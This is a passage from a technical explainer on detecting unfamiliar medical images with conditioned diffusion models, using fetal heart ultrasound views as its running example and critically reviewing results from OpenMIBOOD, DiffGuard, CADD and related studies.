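Variation among the familiar images raises the left-hand side, and the unfamiliar images' resemblance to them lowers the right-hand side. A detector can often handle either problem alone. If the familiar images are nearly alike, τ can be low, and even a close lookalike will exceed it. If the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones, τ can be high. When both problems occur, a τ high enough to accept the most unusual familiar image also accepts the lookalikes.

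Variation in the training images also affects what the model learns. In *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022), You, Cui and colleagues trained simple networks to reconstruct the features of factory photographs showing 15 kinds of product. A network trained on all 15 kinds reached a lower reconstruction error than networks trained on one kind each, but it was much worse at detecting defects. They explain that copying the input is easier than learning what 15 kinds of object look like. In a layer that computes y = xw + b, training can push w towards the identity matrix and b towards zero, so that the layer reproduces its input, including any defects.

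Methods that don't use reconstruction can also become less accurate when the training images vary more. One that compares a student network with its teacher detected defective bottles with an AUROC of 99.0% after training on bottles alone, but 84.0% after training on all 15 kinds of item. Another method's AUROC fell only from 99.9% to 97.9%.

A diffusion model cannot copy its input in quite the same way, because the copy would still contain the noise. You et al. added noise to their network's input as one of three remedies. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) argues that noise prevents copying but leaves a separate problem, "inter-class interference", in which the training data for different classes disturb one another. The paper calls this inevitable when one model covers several classes. It demonstrates the problem with denoising autoencoders, which are closely related to diffusion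 models, but on toy shapes, so it is unclear how severe the problem is for medical images.

### Five views of a beating heart

During a heart scan, the sonographer sweeps the transducer from the fetal abdomen towards the head. The International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology, ISUOG (2023), describes the views along the way in its guidelines on fetal cardiac screening. Mishra and colleagues use these five as their familiar classes:

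| View | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Four-chamber | The two upper and two lower chambers, with a wall between the left and right sides |
| Left ventricular outflow tract | The aorta leaving the left ventricle |
| Right ventricular outflow tract | The pulmonary artery leaving the right ventricle and dividing in two |
| Three-vessel | The pulmonary artery, aorta and superior vena cava, from widest to narrowest |
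| Three-vessel-and-trachea | The arch of the aorta and a second arch forming a V beside the windpipe |

The four-chamber view and the three-vessel-and-trachea view of the fetal heart have little in common except the surrounding chest. But according to ISUOG, the right outflow tract view and the views above it form a continuum, and what appears in a still frame depends on the transducer angle, the fetus's position and the exact plane.

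Images of the same view also differ. A normal fetal heart beats 120 to 160 times a minute, so its valves open and close within half a second. The heart usually points about 45 degrees to the left of the chest's midline, but 25 or 65 degrees can also be normal. *Temporal HeartNet* (2017), a paper on automated heart screening, reports that the heart's appearance varies considerably even in standard planes, because it is hard to standardise how sonographers acquire images.

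The sweep begins at the upper abdomen, just below the four-chamber view. Both cross-sections have a rounded outline, with the spine at the back and the aorta beside it. Fluid looks dark on ultrasound, so the stomach in one and the heart chambers in the other appear as dark areas surrounded by brighter tissue. An abdominal image may therefore look more like a four-chamber view than some other heart views do.

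### An invented example with five views

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any two heart views are 0.6 apart on some measure of distance, and that a correct reconstruction is 0.1 from its input. Suppose also that an abdomen image is 0.6 from the five heart views on average and 0.5 from the nearest one.

Take a model that can produce all five views but returns one of them at random. For a heart image, it picks the right view one time in five, so its mean error is

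1/5 × 0.1 + 4/5 × 0.6 = 0.50

For an abdomen the mean error is 0.60. The gap of 0.10 comes entirely from the lucky guesses. A model that always returns the right view for a heart image has an error of 0.10 for hearts and still at least 0.50 for abdomens, because it can produce only hearts. The gap grows to at least 0.40 entirely because the model reconstructs the familiar images better.

The size of the gap matters because real scores vary. Suppose the detector averages many reconstructions of each image, and these averages still vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 76% for the random model and at least 99.8% for the other model.

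Mishra and colleagues saw such random behaviour when an unconditional model, given a four-chamber view, returned a different heart view. Adding less noise would help the model return the right view, but it would also preserve the layout of an abdomen scan, which the model might then reproduce with an error well below 0.50.

Another option is to make many random reconstructions and keep the one closest to the input. In the invented example, ten attempts would include the right view 89% of the time but require ten times as much computation as one attempt. If the model receives information that identifies the right view, one attempt is enough.

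### Images that are plainly different

Many medical images vary less than images of fetal hearts do, because clinics acquire them with dedicated devices under standard protocols. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes this argument for photographs of the retina. Detection can be easy on such images, and in this study both the classical program with hand-made features and ResNet-18, a small neural network, reached an AUROC of 1.000. The classical program did best on external data when the images were shrunk to an eighth of their width and height. At that size, it took 31 milliseconds per image without a graphics card.

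The classifier relied most on the roundness of the bright region, dark corners and an even texture. A standard retinal photograph is a bright disc on a dark background, so the classifier can largely recognise the format of the picture without using details of the retina.

The test was more favourable to the programs than these figures suggest. Both programs learned from labelled examples of what to reject, which made up 80% of the internal images. The paper describes the external data as unseen, but it lists the same skin and endoscopy collections in both the internal and external data. About 96% of the external images were not standard retinal photographs, so a program that rejected everything would have been about 96% accurate. The researchers work for VUNO, which makes software for reading retinal photographs. This casts little doubt on the main finding, that detecting a large visible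 difference does not require an elaborate detector, but the test does not show that an unsupervised detector would do as well.

A model may also classify an image as familiar when a person can plainly see that it is different. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models that match medical images with written descriptions. One of them, UniMed-CLIP, reached an AUROC of only 62.9% for detecting everyday photographs with a standard score. Adding clinical detail to the descriptions raised its AUROC for unseen diagnoses (near-OOD) from 53.7% to 67.9%, but lowered it for everyday photographs (far-OOD) to 13.3%. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put nearly all such photographs into a single category with high confidence.

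### Resemblance in the OpenMIBOOD benchmarks

OpenMIBOOD tests resemblance more broadly, with 14 datasets grouped around three classifiers. Gutbrod and colleagues use the usual definitions of covariate-shifted, near-OOD and far-OOD images, but they also count a dataset with familiar labels as near-OOD if the shift is large enough to make the classifier unreliable. Head CT therefore counts as near-OOD for their brain MRI classifier, even though the scans show the same patients.

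The other two classifiers work on tissue slides and surgical video. The tissue classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes and from other parts of the slide. Its covariate-shifted images come from other scanners, its near-OOD images from other tumour types and its far-OOD images from cervical and breast cell samples with different stains. The surgical classifier identifies instruments in gallbladder operations. Its covariate-shifted images contain smoke, its near-OOD images show other instruments and operations, and its far-OOD images show bowel polyps and eye surgery.

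The table shows the average AUROC, in per cent, for three of the 24 methods. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the classifier, ViM combines features with the classifier's outputs, and MSP uses only the highest class probability.

| Classifier | Method | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | MDSEns | 99.2 | 91.8 | 100 |
| | ViM | 59.7 | 62.7 | 84.8 |
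| | MSP | 53.4 | 55.9 | 80.9 |
| Surgical video | MDSEns | 65.1 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| | ViM | 72.4 | 81.1 | 55.3 |
| | MSP | 32.0 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| Brain MRI | MDSEns | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| | ViM | 98.8 | 98.4 | 100 |
| | MSP | 37.0 | 53.5 | 78.5 |

All 24 methods work on an already trained classifier and none uses a diffusion model, so the results are better evidence of which images are hard than of how a diffusion detector would perform. MDSEns also had an advantage, because Gutbrod and colleagues fitted its weights to validation images that included unfamiliar ones.

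On tissue slides and brain MRI, far-OOD images were generally easier to detect than near-OOD ones. On tissue slides, MDSEns averaged 91.8% across seven near-OOD sets, scoring about 99% or more on five of them but 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two. Those two came from the same institution, scanner model and staining protocol as the familiar slides, so only the tumour type had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of MDSEns's performance comes from differences in image acquisition. A near-OOD test that changes the scanner along with the disease can therefore make a detector look much better at recognising disease than it is.

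The published FPR@95 values for tissue slides must give the share of familiar images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, because they are whole multiples of 1/251 and there were 251 familiar test images. This is the reverse of the paper's written definition. MDSEns would have to reject 87% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the images in the harder of the two tumour sets, but only 1% to 4% to catch 95% of those from other scanners.

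In surgical video, 19 of the 24 methods did worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, the reverse of the usual order. The classifier has a class for frames without an instrument, and it assigned this label to polyp images with higher scores than it gave familiar frames. This may well be because almost any picture without an instrument fits that class. The classifier was also overconfident on near-OOD images. When it labelled something a grasper, its mean probability was 79% on familiar frames but 94% on frames of unfamiliar robotic instruments.

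### Clinical decisions about the boundary

What counts as familiar depends partly on the intended use, so even an expert cannot settle some cases from the image alone. ISUOG leaves the side-on view of the aortic arch out of routine screening. The five-view classifier has no label for this view, so it should not receive even a good image of it. But when a frame falls between the right outflow tract and the three-vessel view, either label may be close enough, and rejecting the frame would create unnecessary work.

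ISUOG makes the abdomen the first of the five planes in a heart examination, because the stomach's position helps to show whether the organs are on their usual sides. Software that checks whether a heart examination is complete would therefore have to accept abdominal images, even though the five-view classifier needs a detector to reject them.

*Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* (Chotzoglou, Day and colleagues, 2020) trained a detector only on normal four-chamber views and used it to flag hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left ventricle is underdeveloped, with an average AUROC of 81%. The detector was meant to flag malformed hearts, but for a view classifier they are valid four-chamber images. A high out-of-distribution score doesn't distinguish a malformed heart from an abdomen. A person who reviews the rejected frames may notice the malformation, but software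 that discards them while selecting heart frames from a video may lose the most important images of the examination.

Collecting more routine scans is a slow way to make malformed hearts familiar to the detector. ISUOG puts the prevalence of congenital heart disease at 8.2 per 1,000 live births. At that rate, the 359 subjects in Mishra and colleagues' data would include about three cases across all types of malformation. Developers who want the detector to accept these hearts would have to add scans of them deliberately.

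Whether to treat images from a new scanner as familiar depends on how accurate the diagnostic model is on them. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found that fetal ultrasound classifiers lost accuracy on images from a second site and lost more on images from less advanced scanners. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting such changes can be as important as detecting new content, especially when there is too little training data to make the classifier robust. But if a hospital replaced its slide scanner, a detector like MDSEns could reject nearly every slide. The hospital would need to test the diagnostic model on labelled images from the new scanner before deciding.

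## What conditioning tells the model, and when it leads to copying

A diffusion model trained on five views of the heart may turn a four-chamber view into another view. Conditioning the model on extra information about the input can prevent this. But if that information is too detailed, the model may reproduce whatever image it receives, including an abdomen scan that the detector should reject.

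Conditioning adds a third input, c, to the denoiser, so its noise prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, t, c). The training loss is otherwise unchanged.

Each training image comes with a condition c, such as its class label. The ideal guess at the clean image is then an average over the familiar images that fit both xₜ and c. The condition influences this guess most at high noise, when many different images fit xₜ.

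Training never pairs an image of an abdomen with the label "four-chamber view", so a detector's designer can hope, but not be sure, that the network will generate a heart when given that pair.

### How the condition reaches the network

If c is an image, the simplest method is concatenation. The survey *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes stacking c with the noisy image xₜ as extra channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. The network then receives each pixel of c alongside the matching pixel of xₜ, so it gets c in full detail.

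A second method adds features of c at each resolution. Many denoisers are U-Nets, which shrink the image in stages and then enlarge it again. The network resizes c to match each stage and adds the features of c to those of the noisy image, which also preserves position.

Cross-attention suits conditions that are not shaped like the image, such as text. In the latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues, it works as follows:

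Q = W_Q · φ(zₜ), K = W_K · τ(c), V = W_V · τ(c)

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

φ(zₜ) is the network's current features of the noisy code, τ is an encoder for the condition, the three W matrices are learned, and d is the length of each row of Q. Each position in the noisy code has a row in Q, and each element of the condition has a row in K and in V. The softmax turns the match between Q and K into weights. The output at each position is a weighted average of the rows of V, so different parts of the image can draw on different parts of c.

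The condition c can also rescale and shift the network's features. In *Guided reconstruction with conditioned diffusion models for unsupervised anomaly detection*, Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) use c to compute two numbers, γ and β, for each feature channel f, then replace f with f · (γ + 1) + β. Both numbers apply to the whole channel, so c cannot directly adjust one pixel separately from the others.

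### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser may make too little use of c. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthen its effect by combining two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ, t)

The same network makes both the conditional and unconditional predictions, because training replaces c with an empty marker in a random share of the examples. Each denoising step needs two passes through the network. At w = 0, the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger w moves the result further from the unconditional prediction, amplifying the effect of c.

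According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), strong guidance makes images match the condition c more closely but vary less. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three classes drawn as overlapping clouds of points. As the guidance strength w increases, each class moves away from the other two and shrinks into a smaller region. This could cause false alarms in a detector, because strong guidance may pull the reconstruction of an unusual but in-distribution four-chamber view towards a typical one and so raise its reconstruction error.

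### Too little information and too much

The table lists common conditions, starting with those that carry the least of the input.

| Condition | What it specifies | What the model must fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Everything the noise removed |
| Class label | The kind of image | Position, size, brightness and individual anatomy |
| Pooled features (averages over the whole image) | The patterns that are present | Most of their positions |
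| Coarse context | Rough shape and local brightness | Fine structure |
| Whole image | Everything | Nothing |

The order is approximate. A long list of pooled features may reveal more than a short context code, and a detector can combine conditions, as the fetal heart detector does with a class label and image features.

If the model has too little information about the input, it returns a plausible image that does not match it, so even familiar images get large errors. Behrendt and colleagues tested this with models trained on healthy brain MRI. They replaced the input with pure noise, so only the condition could provide information about the patient. The unconditional model returned a generic brain that looked little like the original. A model conditioned on 128 numbers computed from the scan returned a blurry brain with light and dark regions similar to the original's.

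Too much information leads to copying. Suppose that c is the clean image x₀ itself, both in training and in use. The network can then predict the noise perfectly by rearranging the noising formula:

ε̂ = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · c) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

The training loss falls to zero, but the formula contains nothing about hearts or brains, so the reconstruction error would be zero for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Adding more noise to xₜ does not help, because c is free of noise. A real network would only approximate this formula, but getting closer to it lowers the training loss.

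Behrendt and colleagues avoided giving their model the whole image because of this danger. One of their comparison methods, a denoising autoencoder, had a similar problem. It reconstructed healthy brains more accurately than any other model they tested. But in scans of people with multiple sclerosis, where it was supposed to remove the lesions, it reproduced more of them than the conditioned diffusion model did. Its error on lesions was only 2.7 times its error on healthy tissue, compared with 4.5 times for the diffusion model.

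### Coarse context for brain scans

The 128 numbers were a compromise between the two extremes. Behrendt and colleagues wanted to correct the local brightness of reconstructions, which unconditional models often get wrong. MRI brightness varies between scanners and settings, so these models can reconstruct a healthy region too light or too dark, making it look like a lesion in the error map.

The encoder turns each slice of 96 by 96 pixels into 128 numbers, one for every 72 pixels. This leaves room for rough shape and brightness but little fine detail. When half of the encoder's input image was covered, the reconstruction matched the original's brightness only in the uncovered half. The reconstruction still showed the brain's outline, because the noisy image contained it.

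The models were trained only on healthy scans and tested on four sets of scans with lesions. The next table compares the models with and without the condition. The error ratio is the error on lesions divided by the error on healthy tissue. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted lesion and an expert's outline, and 100% is a perfect match.

| Lesions | Error ratio without | Error ratio with | Dice without | Dice with |
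|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 6.2 | 7.4 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 3.4 | 4.5 | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Stroke | 5.0 | 5.7 | 20.2% | 24.2% |
| White matter lesions | 3.2 | 3.1 | 12.1% | 11.6% |

The error ratio rose in three of the four sets and barely changed in the other, whereas it would have fallen if the condition had mainly helped the model to copy lesions. Dice improved by a statistically significant amount for tumours and stroke, but not for multiple sclerosis. Part of the gain came from pretraining the encoder on a separate task, but the tumour score was still 55.7% without that step. The condition added only about 2% to the running time.

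All the Dice scores are optimistic, because Behrendt and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the score on the annotated scans. They also report that conditioning reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the brightness histograms of input and reconstruction by a factor of 2.3 to 17. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the formula they print is a difference between two entropies, which can be zero even when the histograms differ.

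The method maps lesions rather than rejecting images. A detector that used the same condition to reject images might be less sensitive to changes in acquisition, even ones that mislead the diagnostic model, because the condition helps the diffusion model match unusual contrast.

The size of the context code needs tuning, as it does in an autoencoder. Behrendt and colleagues train the encoder together with the denoiser, so the loss rewards the encoder for passing on any detail that makes denoising easier, and only the code's small size prevents copying. They tried five sizes from 32 to 512, and 128 worked best.

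### Training a model to repair the whole image

Baugh, Reynaud and colleagues (2024), in *Image-conditioned Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection*, give their model the whole image by concatenation, but avoid the copying formula by making the condition differ from the target. During training, they artificially damage a healthy image x₀, for example by blending in part of another image, deforming a region or changing its brightness. They use the damaged image as c, and the model has to recover x₀, so copying c increases the loss wherever the image is damaged.

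The method leaves the conditioning image c undamaged in 20% of the training examples, so that the model does not learn to change every image. At test time, the model starts from pure noise and uses the patient's image as c. The method then compares the result with the original by structural similarity (SSIM) to produce a lesion map, and the map's average serves as a score for the whole image.

The researchers used five kinds of artificial damage, training each model on three and monitoring it on the other two. This gives ten combinations, so there are ten models per dataset, and the final map averages all ten. They trained the brain models on data from 653 healthy adults and the retina models on 5,510 photographs of healthy retinas.

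The table compares this ensemble with the best other method in each column. Pixel precision is the average precision for finding lesion pixels, and higher is better.

| Test images | Pixel precision | Best other method | AUROC for whole images | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, T2-weighted MRI | 0.74 | 0.51 | 88% | 87% |
| Brain tumours, T1-weighted MRI | 0.30 | 0.42 | 77% | 85% |
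| Stroke, T1-weighted MRI | 0.25 | 0.11 | 75% | 78% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.19 | 0.10 | 73% | 64% |

The model located lesions much better than the other methods on three of the four datasets, but it was clearly better at judging whole images only on the retinal dataset. Tumours have low contrast on T1-weighted MRI, so even a correct repair changes the pixels very little. For stroke, Baugh and colleagues suspect that differences in scanners and patients made every test image look somewhat abnormal, which would hide the lesions' effect on the overall score.

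Their claim that training guarantees the removal of anomalies is too strong, because the model learned to repair artificial damage and a real lesion may look quite different. The results show that this skill carries over to several real diseases to varying degrees, but they provide much less evidence about images of the wrong organ. In training, any damage was inside an otherwise healthy image, and the model learned to keep the rest. An abdomen scan has no healthy heart around the damage, so the model could well copy most of the scan.

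### Noising the outline and keeping the scan clean

Copying is much less of a risk when the condition does not contain the thing being checked. Before radiotherapy, for example, clinicians or software outline the organs that the radiation should spare, and someone has to check the outlines. Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, built a diffusion model to help with this check.

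The model adds noise only to the outline and is conditioned on the clean CT scan. The CT shows detailed anatomy but contains none of the outline's mistakes, so it can guide the reconstruction without helping the model copy them. If the CT were noised too, the high noise needed to hide errors in the outline would also hide the anatomy needed to correct them. An OOD detector cannot split its input this way, because it has to check the image itself.

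An outline is a 3D grid that marks each voxel as inside or outside the organ. Gaussian noise would not suit these binary values, so at noise level t the method flips each voxel with probability (1 − ᾱₜ)/2. With the standard cosine schedule, this flips about 40% of voxels at t = 700. At t = 1,000, each voxel has an even chance of flipping, so nothing remains of the submitted outline and the model generates a new one from the CT alone.

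The network adds features of the CT at each resolution. It reconstructs the outline from t = 700, 800, 900 and 1,000, using 50 DDIM steps each time, and averages the four results. It then marks a voxel as part of the organ if the average is above 0.5.

Dronne and colleagues trained one model on 2,093 brainstem outlines and another on 1,993 spinal cord outlines, all from head-and-neck CT. They tested both on 278 cases. To simulate errors, they added or removed 2 mm thick slices at the ends of the outlines, or widened the spinal cord outline. They compared the models with a variational autoencoder (VAE) that compresses the CT and the outline into one shared code.

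The output is a map of where the submitted and reconstructed outlines disagree. At each voxel that belongs to only one of them, the map gives the distance to the nearest voxel where they agree. The table shows this distance in voxels, averaged over the altered region. "Found" means the distance increased significantly after the alteration.

| Simulated error | Diffusion, before → after | Diffusion | VAE |
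|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem, top: 2 slices removed | 0.08 → 1.11 | Found | Missed |
| Brainstem, top: 1 slice removed | 0.10 → 0.59 | Found | Missed |
| Brainstem, top: 1 slice added | 0.65 → 0.41 | Missed | Missed |
| Brainstem, top: 2 slices added | 0.64 → 0.41 | Missed | Missed |
| Brainstem, bottom: 1 slice removed | 0.39 → 0.60 | Found | Found |
| Brainstem, bottom: 1 slice added | 0.26 → 0.68 | Found | Found |
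| Spinal cord, top: 3 slices added | 0.60 → 0.93 | Found | Missed |
| Spinal cord, top: 2 slices added | 0.56 → 0.64 | Missed | Missed |
| Spinal cord, top: 1 slice added | 0.47 → 0.42 | Missed | Missed |
| Spinal cord, top: 1 slice removed | 0.20 → 0.76 | Found | Found |
| Spinal cord: widened by 2 | 1.02 → 1.09 | Found | Missed |

The diffusion model found seven of the eleven errors and the VAE found three. All four errors the diffusion model missed were small extensions at the top of an organ. For the brainstem, adding slices even reduced the disagreement, so the model must often have drawn the organ taller than the original outline.

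Dronne and colleagues suggest that a small addition can bring an outline closer to the average of the training set because the training outlines vary a lot, especially where two soft tissues meet. They vary because clinicians drew many of them before clear guidelines existed. More generally, the model compares an outline with past practice, which may differ from the correct boundary.

"Found" here describes an average change across the test cases, and with 278 cases even a tiny change can be statistically significant. The disagreement for the widened spinal cord rose by only 0.07 voxels, or about 0.14 mm. The study tested no real errors, and because it set no threshold for sending an outline to a reviewer, it does not give the share of faulty outlines that a clinic would catch.

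Each diffusion reconstruction took 4.6 seconds, so the four together took about 18 seconds per organ, compared with 0.5 seconds for the VAE. The researchers consider this acceptable if the computer processes cases before the clinician reviews them.

### Healthy labels and patient details

A class label carries too little information to reproduce an unfamiliar image, so it poses hardly any risk of copying. However, the model needs a label for each image. One solution is to label every patient "healthy" and treat whatever the model changes as disease.

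Behrendt and colleagues describe two earlier methods of this kind for brain tumours. They object that such methods need training scans labelled as healthy or diseased, and that a single label gives little information about the individual image. The model must therefore get the patient's anatomy from the noisy image, which limits how much noise the method can add.

In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) partially noised chest X-rays and skin photographs of diseased patients, to levels of 0.5 and 0.3 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. They then denoised the images with the label "healthy" and strong guidance. In their examples, fluid around the lungs diminished and melanomas changed colour. The difference between the original and denoised images is again a lesion map. Conditioning on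 "healthy" doesn't test whether an image shows the right organ, so this design is of little use for screening out unsuitable inputs.

Conditioning information can also come from patient records. The brain shrinks with age, so a scan that would be normal at 80 might be alarming at 50. In *CADD*, Lawry Aguila, Ijishakin and colleagues (2025) condition a 3D latent diffusion model on age and sex, which rescale and shift the network's features. They trained it on 10,276 healthy people from the UK Biobank and fine-tuned it for two other collections of scans. The model produces an abnormality map and an overall abnormality score for each person.

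Age and sex are not features of the image, so they cannot help the model copy a lesion, but they also did not help detection much. The table gives the AUROC for separating patients from healthy people, with and without this conditioning. Both versions include the method's other main component, a repair scheme.

| Scans | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, several neurological diseases | 60.5% | 60.5% |
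| Alzheimer's study, memory problems and dementia | 58.7% | 58.5% |
| Tokyo hospital, tumours and strokes | 71.4% | 76.3% |

Only the Tokyo scans show a clear gain. That test had 58 patients and 32 healthy people, so each AUROC has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the gain could be due to chance. Conditioning on age may partly explain the Alzheimer's result, because a model that accounts for age treats expected ageing as normal, and ageing and Alzheimer's disease have some effects in common. Lawry Aguila and colleagues note that whether this is desirable depends on what the user wants to detect.

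The repair scheme had a larger effect, and it relies on deliberate copying. At each of several noise levels, it replaces a part of the compressed scan only if that part's mismatch with the model is in the top 5% for that scan and above the 95th percentile for healthy people. It copies everything else from the original. This preserves the patient's anatomy, but Lawry Aguila and colleagues think the limit on replacement may be too strict for large lesions. On the Tokyo scans, a VAE without conditioning reached 80.6%, more than CADD's 76.3%. An image of the wrong organ would be an extreme case, since the scheme could replace only a small part of it at a time.

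### When the label comes from a classifier

A gatekeeper already has a source of labels, the classifier that it protects. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DiffGuard*, use this classifier's prediction as the condition. If the image is unfamiliar, none of the classifier's labels is right, and a model that denoises the image towards the predicted label should change it visibly. The output is a decision to accept or reject the whole image. The steps are as follows:

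1. The classifier predicts a label for the image.
2. DDIM runs in reverse and turns the image into noise without adding any randomness. Denoising from this point without a label would return roughly the original image.
3. The model denoises from the same point with guidance towards the predicted label.
4. The method compares the result with the original and rejects the image if they differ too much.

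The noise from step 2 preserves the input, while the label moves the result towards the predicted class. According to Gao and colleagues, weak guidance barely changes unfamiliar images, but strong guidance distorts familiar ones as well. To limit the distortion, they guide only the regions that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. This worked better than guiding the whole image, though less well when the regions were too small.

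They also tested a second form of guidance, which uses the gradient of a classifier instead of a conditional denoiser. This normally requires a separate classifier trained on noisy images, but the separate classifier disagreed with the protected one on nearly 35% of ImageNet photographs, so they applied the protected classifier to the diffusion model's running estimate of the clean image.

DiffGuard's performance depends heavily on the quality of the label. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and two similar collections as the unfamiliar ones, its average AUROC was 90.9%. This rose to 98.4% when Gao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a hypothetical one that gave every familiar image its true label and every unfamiliar image a random label. The higher figure probably overstates what a perfect classifier would achieve, because a real classifier tends to give an unfamiliar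 image the label of the class it most resembles, and that label fits the image better than a random one does.

The invented example with five heart views shows how wrong labels can lead to heart images being rejected. A heart image has an error of 0.1 if the model draws the right view and 0.6 if it draws a wrong one. An abdomen has an error of at least 0.5. If the classifier is right 88% of the time, it mislabels 12% of the heart images, and these have an error of 0.6. A threshold low enough to reject an abdomen at 0.5 would also reject all of the mislabelled hearts.

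Those rejections count as false alarms in OOD detection, but they also stop wrong predictions, because the classifier had mislabeled each of those hearts. An AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images therefore leaves out part of the value of a detector that conditions on a predicted label.

The comparison in the last step can also fail. In *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that a familiar photograph with unusual details may look quite different from its reconstruction, while an unfamiliar one with common textures may look much the same. They instead compare the classifier's responses to the photograph and its reconstruction. DiffGuard is also slow. On one graphics card, it took about 2 seconds per image with a latent diffusion model and 20 seconds with a model that works on pixels.

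### Trying every label in turn

Favero and colleagues use conditioning to classify images, so they need no label in advance. Their method adds noise to the image and denoises it once under each candidate label, using the same noise for every label. The label with the smallest error gets a vote. The method repeats this with 501 random choices of noise and noise level, then picks the label with the most votes. Voting worked better than averaging the errors, probably because errors at high noise can dominate an average.

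The method was tested on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs, both balanced tasks with two labels. Three diffusion models reached accuracies of 84.5% to 86.1% on X-rays and 90.4% to 94.8% on skin, while the best ordinary classifiers reached 91.6% and 95.9%. One of the three diffusion models, the general image generator Stable Diffusion, performed no better than guessing until it was trained further on medical images.

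The votes also provide a measure of uncertainty. If a share p of the votes goes to one of the two labels, the entropy is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when it is evenly split. When Favero and colleagues set aside the 45% of cases with the most uncertain predictions, the accuracy of the retrained Stable Diffusion rose to 95% on X-rays and 100% on skin images. The uncertainty helps to identify likely mistakes on familiar images, but a clinic would still have to handle almost half of all cases itself.

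It is not an OOD score, however, because the votes depend only on which label gives the smaller error, even if both errors are huge. An abdomen image might fit "four-chamber view" slightly better than any other heart view at every noise level, which would make the vote unanimous. The size of the smallest error would be a more natural test of familiarity, since it would be low only if at least one label allowed a good reconstruction. This test would also need no separate classifier, but its computing time grows with the number of labels. Two labels took 3.7 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so five heart views would take about 9 seconds at the same speed.

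## Conditioning on class and image features together: the fetal heart detector

Mishra and colleagues' 2023 detector for fetal heart ultrasound conditions a diffusion model on both a class label and a coarse summary of the image. A label alone carries little information about the individual image, while detailed image features can lead the model to copy other anatomy, such as an abdomen. The label is meant to capture differences between the five heart views, and the summary is meant to capture differences between images of the same view. With both, the model should reconstruct a heart closely but turn any other anatomy into a heart.

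### How the detector works

Mishra and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a view classifier and a denoiser, all on heart images only. The detector processes a new image as follows:

1. The encoder compresses the image from 224 by 224 pixels to a code of 7 by 7 positions, with 128 numbers at each position.
2. Averaging each of the 128 channels over the 49 positions gives the image feature, a list of 128 numbers.
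3. The classifier assigns the image to one of the five heart views, and a label encoder turns that view into another 128 numbers. During training, the true label takes the place of the classifier's prediction.
4. The detector adds noise to the code, and the denoiser removes it with DDIM in 100 steps, guided by both lists of numbers.
5. The decoder turns the cleaned code back into an image.
6. The classifier processes both the original and the reconstruction, and the detector compares the two sets of classifier features.
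7. The detector accepts the image if the two sets are similar enough.

The comparison in step 6 is a cosine similarity:

s = (f₀ · f₀′) / (‖f₀‖ ‖f₀′‖)

Here f₀ is the classifier's feature vector for the original image and f₀′ is its feature vector for the reconstruction. The result is 1 when the two vectors are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The paper calls this the "OOD score", although a high value indicates an in-distribution image. The detector accepts images that score above 0.73 and rejects the rest.

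The autoencoder reproduces heart images well without diffusion, with a structural similarity of 0.956, so compression alone should cause few false alarms. The paper does not report this similarity for other anatomies.

The image feature is coarse by design. Averaging reduces the code from 6,272 numbers to 128 and discards most of the information about position. Mishra and colleagues decided against concatenating the image itself with the noisy input because the model might copy it.

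The detector joins the two lists into one vector of 256 numbers, which reaches every block of the denoiser through cross-attention. If the network treats this vector as a single element, every position in the code receives the same information, because the softmax of a single value is always 1. The condition can then convey that an image contains large dark areas, but not directly where they are. This makes the denoiser less likely to copy an abdomen closely.

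The effect of the conditions also depends on how much noise the detector adds in step 4, which the paper does not state. The level was probably high, because without conditions the model returned an unrelated view for a given heart image. At a low noise level, the layout of the input would have survived. The detector uses the same noise schedule as Graham and colleagues, which leaves the code with a weight of only about 0.005 at t = 1,000. A reconstruction from that level depends almost entirely on the label and the image feature.

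One reconstruction takes 100 passes through the denoiser, while Graham and colleagues' method takes 5,050 in total when it uses 100 noise levels. The paper reports no running times.

Gao and colleagues' DiffGuard also takes its label from a classifier, but it starts from noise that preserves the individual image. The fetal heart detector uses the averaged image feature instead, so it keeps less of the input.

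### Three images, step by step

Suppose the input is a four-chamber view and the classifier labels it correctly. The denoiser's training data often paired this label with similar image features, so the denoiser generates a four-chamber heart of similar shape and texture, and the classifier extracts similar features from both images. In the paper's example, the similarity is 0.77, slightly above the threshold, so the detector accepts the image.

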